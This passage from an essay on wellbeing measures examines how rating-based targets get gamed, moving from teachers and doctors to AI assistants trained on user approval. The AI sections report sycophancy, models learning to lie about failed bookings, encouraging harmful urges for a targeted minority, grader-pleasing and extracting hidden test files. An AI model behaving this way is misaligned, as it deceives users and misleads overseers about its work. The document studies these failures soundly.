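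Students were assigned to professors at random, so able students choosing certain professors cannot explain this pattern. But the study does not show that professors changed their teaching to get better ratings, and Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason for the pattern. Less experienced professors may have kept closely to the exam, which they saw in advance, while experienced ones taught the subject more deeply. If so, the high ratings reflect misdirected effort rather than cheating. The differences were also modest. A professor who was one standard deviation better for later learning raised students' later results by 5% of a standard deviation. Still, a college that promoted the professors with the best ratings would, on average, promote those whose students learned slightly less of lasting value.

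Patients' ratings of their doctors raise a similar worry, though the evidence is weaker. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used an American survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Respondents rated their health care and said how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The study also tracked deaths among 36,428 of the respondents over an average of 3.9 years.

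The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied quarter (range of uncertainty 5% to 53%), after adjustment for age, income, health, earlier medical spending and other factors. The most satisfied patients also spent about 9% more on health care the following year and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. One explanation is that doctors please patients by giving them drugs and tests they ask for but don't need, some of which cause harm.

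Another explanation is that very ill people depend on and appreciate their doctors more. Fenton and colleagues tested this by leaving out people who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their health as poor. The difference in risk grew to 44%, which counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because some of the remaining people may have been more ill than their survey answers showed. Other studies have linked higher patient satisfaction to lower death rates in hospital. Fenton's study therefore shows only a correlation and does not establish that satisfying patients raises their risk of death.

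Fenton and colleagues also cite research finding that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced scans for recent back pain. This fits the idea that rewards misdirect effort, but doctors who accept such contracts may differ from other doctors in other ways.

Targets can also produce both gaming and real improvement. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and long waits became much less common. But some hospitals left patients outside in ambulances until staff were ready for them, so that the four hours would start later. Those patients gained nothing, and the ambulances could not answer other calls. So people can also game measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as waiting time.

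### How governments protect their measures

The most obvious safeguard is to have the survey run by someone other than the people being judged on its results. Frey and Stutzer suggest that an independent body should collect wellbeing data, much as independent central banks set interest rates. The UK already does something like this, since the ONS is part of the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. An AI company that surveys its own users has no such separation. Frey and Stutzer note that nobody has yet tested how well such rules would protect a happiness index that mattered politically.

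Official statisticians in the UK also announce release dates in advance, so that a minister cannot hold back a bad figure until after an election. This makes the timing of results harder to manipulate, but it doesn't protect the survey itself.

Fixed questions help with that, but fixing only the wellbeing questions is not enough. Gallup kept its wellbeing questions in the same order, and the scores still moved because the political questions before them changed. A statistical office therefore also has to control what comes before the wellbeing questions. When it must change something, it can give the old version to a random half of respondents for a few months. Without such a comparison, Gallup would have found it much harder to correct its 2008 scores.

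Publishing several indicators makes manipulation harder because a government would have to distort all of them. Frey and Gallus also point out that observers can spot a distortion more easily when one figure moves differently from the rest. But several indicators also give ministers more good news to choose from. If ten unrelated indicators were each equally likely to rise or fall, at least one would rise in 99.9% of years. Using several indicators works best if the office chooses the list in advance and publishes all the figures together.

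The National Student Survey has rules against putting pressure on respondents. According to the Office for Students' *National Student Survey 2026* (2025), universities may not tell students how to respond, discourage them from using a particular point on the scale, draw attention to what employers might think of bad results, or hold compulsory sessions for completing the survey. The regulator judges each case by how students understood the message, not by what staff intended. But it normally asks the university to investigate first, and commissions an outside investigation only in some cases, such as when there is a conflict of interest.

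Student Voice AI (2026), a company that sells analysis of student feedback, says the official quality report for 2026 records no results withheld because of such pressure. The rules may be working, or students may not be reporting problems. Universities in England also no longer have to promote the survey, so their staff have fewer occasions to say something that could count as pressure.

These safeguards protect the survey, but they cannot prevent misdirected effort. If doctors began to please patients at the expense of the patients' health, an independent office would accurately report that satisfaction had risen. To discover the harm, it would also have to track the patients' later health, as Carrell and West tracked students' results in later courses.

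## What happens when an AI system is trained on what people say they like or feel?

An AI system can learn to please people at their own expense without anyone deciding that it should, because training makes behavior that scored well more likely. A doctor who orders a needless scan to please a patient, by contrast, does so knowingly. The evidence comes from systems that companies or researchers trained on approval, such as a thumbs-up. No company has said publicly that it trains a system on life satisfaction.

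### From a survey answer to a training signal

Surveys produce far too few answers to train a chatbot directly. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users who each receive ten replies a day, and every month the company asks one user in a thousand how satisfied they are with their life. If everyone responds, it gets 10,000 answers for 3 billion replies, or one answer for every 300,000 replies. To give every reply a score, the company would have to predict the answers:

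1. Survey a sample of users and link each answer to that person's recent conversations.
2. Train a second model to predict the answer from the conversations.
3. Have the assistant write several replies to the same message, score each reply with the prediction model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
4. Release the new version, survey its users and start again.

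AI companies already do something similar with simpler judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers commonly train a "preference model" to predict which replies people prefer, then use its predictions as the score. Most of the data records people's short-term preferences, which may differ from what is good for them.

Errors can enter at every step. People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. The prediction model learns correlations rather than causes, so if satisfied users often thank the assistant, the model may give a high score to any reply that gets thanks. Once people have talked to the assistant for a month, it has partly influenced their next answers, so a new survey won't necessarily correct earlier mistakes.

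The third step also makes errors in the predictions matter more, because it favours replies whose predictions are too high:

predicted gain = real gain + prediction error

Suppose the assistant writes 32 replies to one message. Their real effects on life satisfaction vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 points, and so do the errors in predicting those effects. On average, the reply with the highest prediction will have a predicted gain of about 0.03 points, but only half of that gain will be real. The company would overstate the benefit but still pick a better reply, on average, than it would by chance.

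Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. If the prediction model adds 0.02 points to any reply that praises the user, and praise has no real effect, the assistant can raise its score in every conversation by praising the user. Praise is also easier to produce than a solution to someone's problem, so the assistant may learn it faster during training.

### Five ways to raise the score

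Suppose a user called Daniel hates his job and rates his life at 5. An assistant trained on predicted life satisfaction could raise its score in at least five ways.

| Route | What the assistant might do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Help Daniel find a job he likes | His life |
| Flatter | Tell him his manager envies his talent | His mood when he answers |
| Lower expectations | Persuade him that most jobs are worse | What he hopes for, or what he means by a 5 |
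| Choose the moment | Prompt him to answer just after good news | The error in his answer |
| Deter unhappy users | Give curt replies when he complains, so that he leaves | Who answers the survey |

Only the first clearly makes Daniel better off. Lowering his expectations sometimes helps too, for example if he has been comparing himself with billionaires, but it would raise the score even if his expectations were reasonable. A company can stop the assistant from choosing when he is surveyed by fixing the date, unless the assistant can work out the date and cheer him up beforehand.

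Driving unhappy users away has the same effect as dropout in a trial. If the company trains only on answers from people who stay, the score won't penalize the system for driving Daniel away.

If curt replies to complaints happen to precede higher average scores, training will make them more common, even if the assistant doesn't plan it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

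In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

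Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A simple example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If w is the weight on thumbs, the totals are:

candid reply = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering reply = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w

The flattering reply ranks above the candid one when w is above 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.15. Either change alone raises w to 0.35, which leaves the candid reply ahead, but both together raise it to 0.5, which puts the flattering reply ahead.

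The thumbs signal's share of the blame is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the signal. It also said that thumbs-down ratings are often useful because they usually mean something went wrong.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally produced good results, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required before a launch measured it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch the update.

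The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. It also used side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which could favour flattery too. A model that has learned to win approval will look better on a test that measures approval.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how it would measure that, and it did not say in either account that it would stop training on thumbs ratings.

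OpenAI discovered this fault quickly because the flattery was obvious. A model that gradually led people to expect less from their lives would not cause the same outcry.

### What happened with simulated users

Researchers had shown before this episode that training on users' approval can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users.

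In one experiment, an AI assistant had to book things like flights, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another experiment, users talked about urges such as taking drugs, and some gave better ratings if the assistant encouraged them. The assistant learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

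When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give it to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that looked only at averages could easily miss this. If an update raised life satisfaction by 0.05 points for 98% of users and lowered it by one point for the other 2%, the average would still rise by about 0.03 points.

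Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm, with mixed results. When they used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Lowering people's hopes is one way to raise a score, and it is harder to spot than a lie. The researchers also mixed in standard safety training. In the experiment about urges, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests often failed to detect the problem even without the safety training.

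The researchers wrote the instructions that told simulated users how to rate, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. They admit that one of their four settings, in which users try something harmful and enjoy it, is unrealistic. But the experiment does show that if even a few people would reward the behaviour, ordinary training can lead a model to find them. Similar behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small by current standards.

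### Do people prefer advice that says they are right?

Experiments with real people suggest that many reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified or one that treated it as unjustified.

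After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the agreeable version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its replies 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A company that trained on any of these ratings would have favoured the version that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

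However, the disagreeable version had instructions to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study therefore compared flattery with condemnation, and people who preferred flattery might have liked balanced advice even more. The quarrels were also ambiguous, so some participants may have been right. In a separate experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Replies that agreed with that judgment still got lower ratings than flattering ones, which makes it less likely that people were just objecting to unfair criticism. Both experiments measured what people intended to do rather than whether they made up.

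A longer version of the study, with three experiments and 2,405 people, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. In it, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also report that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues, a team of two Anthropic researchers and two from outside the company, searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. They also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. In that set, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

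Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When people seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, their ratings were well below average. But when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were above average. This suggests that ratings can reveal harm people have noticed, but that people may still give high ratings when they haven't noticed the harm.

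These are correlations among people who chose to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering behaviour, they had Claude write 32 replies and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random. So a training signal need not share all the biases of users' ratings, but this one did not correct the problem.

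### Models that learn to please the grader

An AI system may learn to aim for a high score rather than the behaviour its developers wanted the score to encourage. These aims are hard to tell apart when the right behaviour also scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training.

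The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies wrote code in the style they had learned the grader preferred, the model was probably trying to please the grader.

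On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones when the documents described a conflict between the grader and either users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between users and leadership, so the models had not just become more obedient in general.

Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested honesty. They gave the model a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

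If this carries over to wellbeing, a model trained on predicted life satisfaction might pursue high predictions even when it had reason to think they were wrong. The study doesn't show that it would. It used versions of o3 without safety training, on tasks about code and honesty, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. There are newer signs of the same tendency in released models, though. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract the hidden tests that would decide its score. But that grader was software, and it is much harder for a model to influence a person's life than a test file.

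### Reasons to be less worried

Training on what people say they want may still be better than selecting whatever keeps them clicking, as many products already do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, then asked whether the person wanted to see posts like each one.

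Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what people would engage with, chose much angrier posts than those in a chronological feed. Users preferred the political posts in the chronological feed to those the algorithm chose. When researchers instead picked the ten posts each user said they most wanted to see, the selection was less angry, sad and partisan than Twitter's.

The feed also contained fewer posts from the other political side, which explains nearly all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may simply have asked to hear less from their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular posts in favour of less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

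This is good evidence that asking people is better than counting their clicks, at least over a single page of posts. It is weaker evidence about training. Milli and colleagues used people's actual answers about roughly 20 posts, so there were no predictions to exploit. The people who wrote the posts also couldn't change them to score better in the survey. A chatbot, by contrast, writes each reply for one person and may write millions of replies during training.

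Covertly influencing people through a chatbot may also be harder than it seems. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. Some voters received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could have been zero. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

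One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. Even those who did changed their views only slightly. Users of the covert version were also a little more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, so a company that manipulated its users might lose some of them.

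These results are less reassuring for wellbeing than for politics, because people seldom ask a chatbot about basic income, but many talk to it about their work, relationships and health. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot favoured social media without saying so. Those people's views of social media became more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

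Even small effects could mislead a company. Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on an index that Velez and colleagues built from three questions. If a chatbot could shift life satisfaction ratings by as much, and those ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average would change by about 0.07 points. That is tiny for any one person but larger than the 0.05 points a company might hope to gain from a good update, so the company could mistake persuasion for an improvement in people's lives.

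Developers can also train a fault out of a model once they know about it. The sharp fall in Claude's sycophancy between spring and September 2026 is encouraging, although Anthropic defined and measured sycophancy itself. Anthropic was also working on a fault that had been well known for more than a year. Developers are less likely to have a test for faults that users enjoy and nobody has identified.

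### Does approval stand in for life satisfaction?

Most of these studies measure approval of a reply or a conversation, usually within minutes of it. Approval is a poor substitute for life satisfaction, because people can approve of advice that damages a friendship or confirms a false belief. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, most people who received advice from GPT-4o said they had followed it, but weeks later they were no better off than the control group.

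Asking people about their life satisfaction some weeks later would probably reward flattery less. A compliment may earn a thumbs-up today without changing how someone rates their life next month. People would also have had time to regret a bad decision. But a delayed survey would miss harms that people never notice, such as a false belief they still hold.

It would also give the company a much weaker signal to train on. Someone who receives ten replies a day gets 300 between monthly surveys, and her survey answer can't show which of them mattered. Her rating may move by a point for reasons unrelated to the assistant, while the combined effect of all 300 replies may be a few hundredths of a point. The prediction model would need other clues, and the easiest to find are in the conversation, such as whether she sounds cheerful or says thank you. A company trying to train on life satisfaction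 could therefore end up training largely on approval.

If the company did get a clear signal, the main danger would be that the system changes how people judge their lives. Training on long-term life satisfaction scores would reward this more than flattery, because a change in what someone expects from life can last for years after the effect of flattery has worn off. This is a prediction, since nobody has published an experiment that trains one version of an assistant on thumbs ratings and another on life satisfaction. Such an experiment would have to compare the two versions on something neither had trained on, such as how well friends and relatives thought the users were doing.

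## Should wellbeing be the target, one indicator among several, or a check, and who decides?

A company with a good measure of life satisfaction would still have to decide whether to maximise it, weigh it against other things, or use it only to detect harm. Economists have debated the same choice for governments, most directly in 2020 in the journal *Behavioural Public Policy*.

### The case for a single goal

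Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *A Happy Choice*, argue that governments should aim for life satisfaction. Politicians would set the total budget. Officials would then rank every possible policy by how much life satisfaction it produces per pound, and fund policies from the top of the list until the money ran out. The last policy they could afford sets a minimum, λ. After that they can judge each new proposal separately:

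fund it if extra life satisfaction / net cost > λ

A common unit can reveal waste. Suppose one department pays £20,000 for each WELLBY while another turns down projects that would cost £5,000 per WELLBY. Moving £1 million from the first department to the second would lose 50 WELLBYs and gain 200.

Frijters and colleagues expect spending to shift towards mental health and relationships. In a British survey, income accounted for only about 10% of the variation in life satisfaction that researchers could explain, while health, work and having a partner accounted for most of the rest. But all these factors together explained only 19% of the total variation, and the links were correlations, which may not be causal. The figures may help policymakers look for good policies, but they don't show which ones work.

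Layard and De Neve (2023), in *The Case for Wellbeing*, argue on philosophical grounds that a government's overriding objective should be how people feel about their lives. They think a government with several goals can decide how much of one is worth how much of another only if it has a single overriding objective. They choose feelings because people can explain why health is good by saying that being ill feels awful, but can give no further reason why it matters how people feel.

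Consistent decisions require fixed exchange rates between goals, but those rates need not come from life satisfaction. A government could vote to give up 50 WELLBYs to prevent one wrongful imprisonment. If it applied that rate everywhere, it would avoid the waste in the example above. People also seem to care about things that never affect how they feel. Most would not want their spouse to deceive them, even if they never found out. If they are right to care about this, an assistant that kept a user contented by hiding bad news would be harming the user, and a satisfaction score would not show the harm.

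Frijters and colleagues admit that people can lie about their satisfaction and that a questionnaire's design can change their answers, but they argue that an imperfect measure can still be useful. Health officials have compared treatments for decades using quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length of life with its quality, and have improved the measure along the way. This is a good argument for governments but a weaker one for AI companies. The original health measure relied on survey respondents who judged hypothetical illnesses and had not spent the previous month talking to a drug company. An AI company would be surveying people who had been talking to its product, which could have influenced their answers.

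### The case for a dashboard

Durand (2020), a former chief statistician of the OECD, argues in *What should be the goal of public policies?* that governments should consult a dashboard of indicators at every stage of policy. She calls a single-goal approach an "automatic pilot".

One of her objections is that people's evaluations of their lives, their emotions and their sense of purpose have different causes, so no single measure can represent all three. Frijters and colleagues point out that people who score highly on one tend to score highly on the others, and that much the same circumstances predict all three. Life satisfaction may therefore be a reasonable summary of a large change, such as losing a job, but it could still mislead a company whose product affects one component much more than the others. For example, an assistant that took over a retired teacher's volunteer work might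 make her days more pleasant but leave her feeling less useful.

Durand also argues that things like health matter in themselves, so officials cannot measure their full value by their effect on life satisfaction. Suppose a literacy class teaches adults to read but leaves everyone's satisfaction unchanged. On the single-goal view, the class is worth only the money it saves elsewhere. Layard and De Neve would have to accept this, but many people would take it as a reason to reject their view.

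Her remaining objection concerns distribution. Suppose an update could raise the satisfaction of either 1,000 people from 8 to 8.1 or 1,000 other people from 3 to 3.09. The total gains are 100 and 90 points, so a simple sum favours helping the more satisfied group. If gains for the less satisfied group count double, their total rises to 180 and the sum favours helping them instead. Frijters and colleagues accept that a government might use such weights and suggest asking the public to choose them. Life satisfaction scores cannot supply the weights, so even a government with a single goal must also decide how much each group's gains should count.

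A dashboard also leaves that decision to people. If it shows average satisfaction and the number of miserable people both rising, someone has to choose which to act on. The dashboard makes the choice visible, but it also lets a minister or manager cite whichever indicator has improved. The two sides are closer in practice than in theory, since Frijters and colleagues themselves describe wellbeing as part of a "policy indicator dashboard" in discussing next steps for governments.

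In *Top-down and bottom-up views of public choice*, Chater (2020) rejects an overall goal. He would start from the many goals, plans and rules that people already have and resolve conflicts between them one at a time. This fits how people treat some rules. A company that refuses to read users' private messages usually regards privacy as a limit on how it may pursue wellbeing, and doesn't calculate how many WELLBYs reading them would be worth. But someone who settles each conflict separately could easily miss the department that pays four times too much.

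### Can one question cover everything people care about?

Several of the economists behind the research on calibration questions co-wrote *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines wellbeing as what people would choose for themselves if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Nobody can observe such choices, so the researchers look for real decisions that people have considered carefully.

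Researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to train. The students predicted how happy and satisfied with life they would be in each programme, and rated features such as its prestige. The researchers then estimated how much of one feature students would give up for another, once from the rankings and once from the predictions. The two estimates typically differed by 60% or more.

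This suggests that the students wanted more than happiness or satisfaction. But they were predicting how they would feel in jobs they had not started, and people are often wrong about how they will feel. Some may also have chosen badly. If a student picks a famous hospital to impress her parents and regrets it, her later satisfaction is a better guide to her wellbeing than her ranking.

Frijters and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made hypothetical choices, such as between more sleep and more income. Predicted happiness explained 38% of the variation in students' choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life, such as purpose and social status, raised this only to 41%. So happiness accounts for most of what researchers can predict about such choices. But a policy could still be a mistake because of its effect on one of the other aspects, even if that aspect matters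 little in most choices.

Benjamin and colleagues propose to ask about many aspects of life and weight them by the trade-offs people say they would make. With two aspects, the change in a person's index is:

change = change in satisfaction + weight × change in independence

Suppose an update raises a user's life satisfaction by 0.10 points and lowers her sense of independence by 0.20. If she values a point of independence at 0.6 points of satisfaction, her index changes by 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.02, so she is slightly worse off. If the survey underestimated the weight she gives independence by 60%, putting it at 0.24, the index would rise by 0.05 and the company would launch the update.

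The method also takes a lot of work. The researchers began with over 100 possible questions, expanded the list to more than 2,000 aspects of wellbeing, and now have to shorten it. They must also avoid counting things twice, since people may already take their independence into account when they rate their satisfaction.

In *What is the point of behavioural public policy?*, Chater (2022) doubts that people have stable weights to discover. He describes experiments by the psychologist Eldar Shafir, who offered people a middling option and one with both very good and very bad features. Most people picked the mixed option when asked which to select, and most also picked it when asked which to reject. Chater argues that people invent a justification to fit the question, so they look for good features when selecting and bad ones when rejecting.

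If so, the weights in an index may depend on how the survey words each trade-off. That is a serious problem for a result as small as −0.02. Wording matters less when one side of the trade-off far outweighs the other, because few people would give up all their friends for a slightly better job, however the question is worded. People probably also form their satisfaction ratings on the spot, and those ratings still predict some of their later actions.

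Benjamin and colleagues agree with Frijters and colleagues that governments should collect wellbeing data and test how policies affect them. They disagree mostly about timing. Frijters and colleagues would use the wellbeing measure now and improve it as they go, while Benjamin and colleagues fear governments would fixate on it as they have on GDP.

### Who has the right to decide?

Even a perfect wellbeing index would not give anyone the authority to maximise it. The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, defend "pragmatic subjectivism", the view that governments should usually promote wellbeing as the people concerned understand it, even though people can be wrong about what is good for them. For example, an official who believes that only pleasure matters should not try to make a monastery more comfortable if the monks care more about devotion.

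Life satisfaction surveys partly achieve this, because each person judges their life by their own standards. But the monks may not care much about being satisfied either. A government that follows Haybron and Tiberius has to find out what people value before it chooses a measure.

The capabilities approach, which Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, focuses instead on what people are able to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. Measuring capabilities would have revealed the deprivation of the Bengali widows who said they were in good health. But someone has to decide which capabilities count. Nussbaum proposes a list of ten, while Sen would leave the choice to public debate.

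The two views can conflict over a programmer who has forgotten how to code without AI and doesn't mind. Haybron and Tiberius would give her own values great weight, while someone who follows the capabilities approach might count the lost skill as a harm. Both could support giving her an easy way to relearn the skill, which would leave the decision to her.

Frey and Stutzer think citizens should decide such matters through democratic institutions. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, argues that wellbeing research should inform public debate, and that a government that merely maximises wellbeing scores reduces citizens to "metric stations", people who report their condition but have no say. Frey and Gallus (2022), in *Political economy of happiness*, add that citizens will benefit from happiness research only if parties compete for power.

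People also seem to value having a say, apart from the result. Stutzer describes an experiment in which the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either by direct vote or through representatives. The two groups chose similar projects, but people who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to consider it fair.

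A government that maximised wellbeing could justify letting people vote on the grounds that they like voting, but it would then have a reason to cancel a bitter referendum if it made everyone miserable. Stutzer would not accept that reason. Stutzer also thinks that satisfaction scores cannot settle some questions, such as whether a government may raise the scores with mood-altering drugs. A company faces a similar question if it can offer a lonely person an artificial friend that makes them content to have no other friends.

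### What changes when a company decides?

Frey and Stutzer's solution relies on institutions that companies lack, such as elections and opposition parties. But users can switch to a rival chatbot in minutes, whereas a citizen who dislikes a government may have to emigrate. This is a reason to demand less of companies than of governments, just as we don't expect restaurants to let customers vote on the menu.

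Being able to leave an assistant is poor protection against the harms that matter most here. Users who don't notice that an assistant has lowered their hopes have no reason to leave it. Others may be too attached to leave, or may have to use the assistant their employer has chosen. People the product affects indirectly, such as a user's children, cannot leave.

A company that earns more from frequent users also has a reason to prefer a wellbeing measure that rises with use. Politicians are tempted by flattering measures too, but independent statistical offices publish figures that the politicians' opponents can use against them. A company usually holds the only data on what its users do, and can decide whether anyone else sees that data.

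A score based only on users can also leave out everyone else. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) argue that a well-aligned assistant has to balance the claims of the user, the developer and society without favouring any of them, or itself, too much. If an assistant helps a café owner write 200 fake reviews, an average of users' life satisfaction would record any gain to the owner but not the harm to rival cafés and their customers.

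One way to respect users' values is to let them set the goals. A user might tell her assistant to help her finish a thesis, make her attempt each section before it offers a draft, and stop chatting after 11 pm. The company could ask her every month whether she was making progress towards those goals. This approach doesn't require her to care about life satisfaction, and it is close to what Haybron and Tiberius recommend for governments.

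But an assistant could raise this score by persuading her to choose easier goals. The company could reduce this risk by having her set goals outside the conversation and delaying any change by a day. The company would also have to choose the default settings, which many people would never change. It could not simply average the results, because finishing a thesis and getting to bed on time are not equal achievements.

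Jonathan Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposes that a company identify and involve the community its product affects, choose a useful measure, use that measure to judge managers or steer the algorithm, and revise it over time. He cites two companies that had already tried something similar with less community participation. YouTube began using measures of user satisfaction around 2015, and Facebook adopted wellbeing measures in 2017.

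Facebook's experience shows why Stray was right to include revision. The company changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it scored partly by counting comments and shares. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook staff had warned in internal memos that the change was making discussion on the site angrier, because outrage attracts comments. Involving the community might have exposed this sooner. The community is harder to define for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users in many countries. A company could pay a randomly chosen panel in each country to debate the measures, but the panels would have little power if the company could ignore their advice.

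### Four ways to use the measure

A company can use a wellbeing measure to train a model, choose which version to launch, block harmful updates, or let outsiders check the model's effects. How much error and gaming is acceptable depends on the use.

| Use | Tolerance for random error | Tolerance for bias | Tolerance for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Moderate, with enough data | Very low | Very low |
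| Launch criterion | Moderate, if the company expects exaggerated gains | Low | Low |
| Guardrail | Moderate, if it only has to catch large harms | Moderate, unless the bias hides harm | Moderate, if teams can't keep retrying |
| Periodic outside audit | High | Moderate, if auditors have other evidence | Moderate, if the company can't influence the survey |

When developers use a wellbeing score as a training signal, no one reviews each adjustment to the model, so a score that consistently overrates flattery will keep reinforcing it. Giving the score a small weight alongside other signals slows this but doesn't reliably prevent it, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests.

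Suppose a company tests four versions of a product on 2,500 people each and launches the one with the highest average life satisfaction. The versions' true effects on life satisfaction have a standard deviation of 0.02 points, and the random error in each version's average will be about 0.04 points. On average, the version it launches will seem 0.046 points better than one chosen at random, but will really be only 0.009 points better.

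Bias in a wellbeing score can lead a team to choose the worse version of a product. If flattery adds 0.05 points to one version's score, that version will tend to beat a rival that makes people's lives 0.04 points better. A launch involves few enough decisions that staff can read conversations and ask why a version won. But this helps only if they are willing to reject the winner, and a team whose bonus depends on launching may be unwilling to do so.

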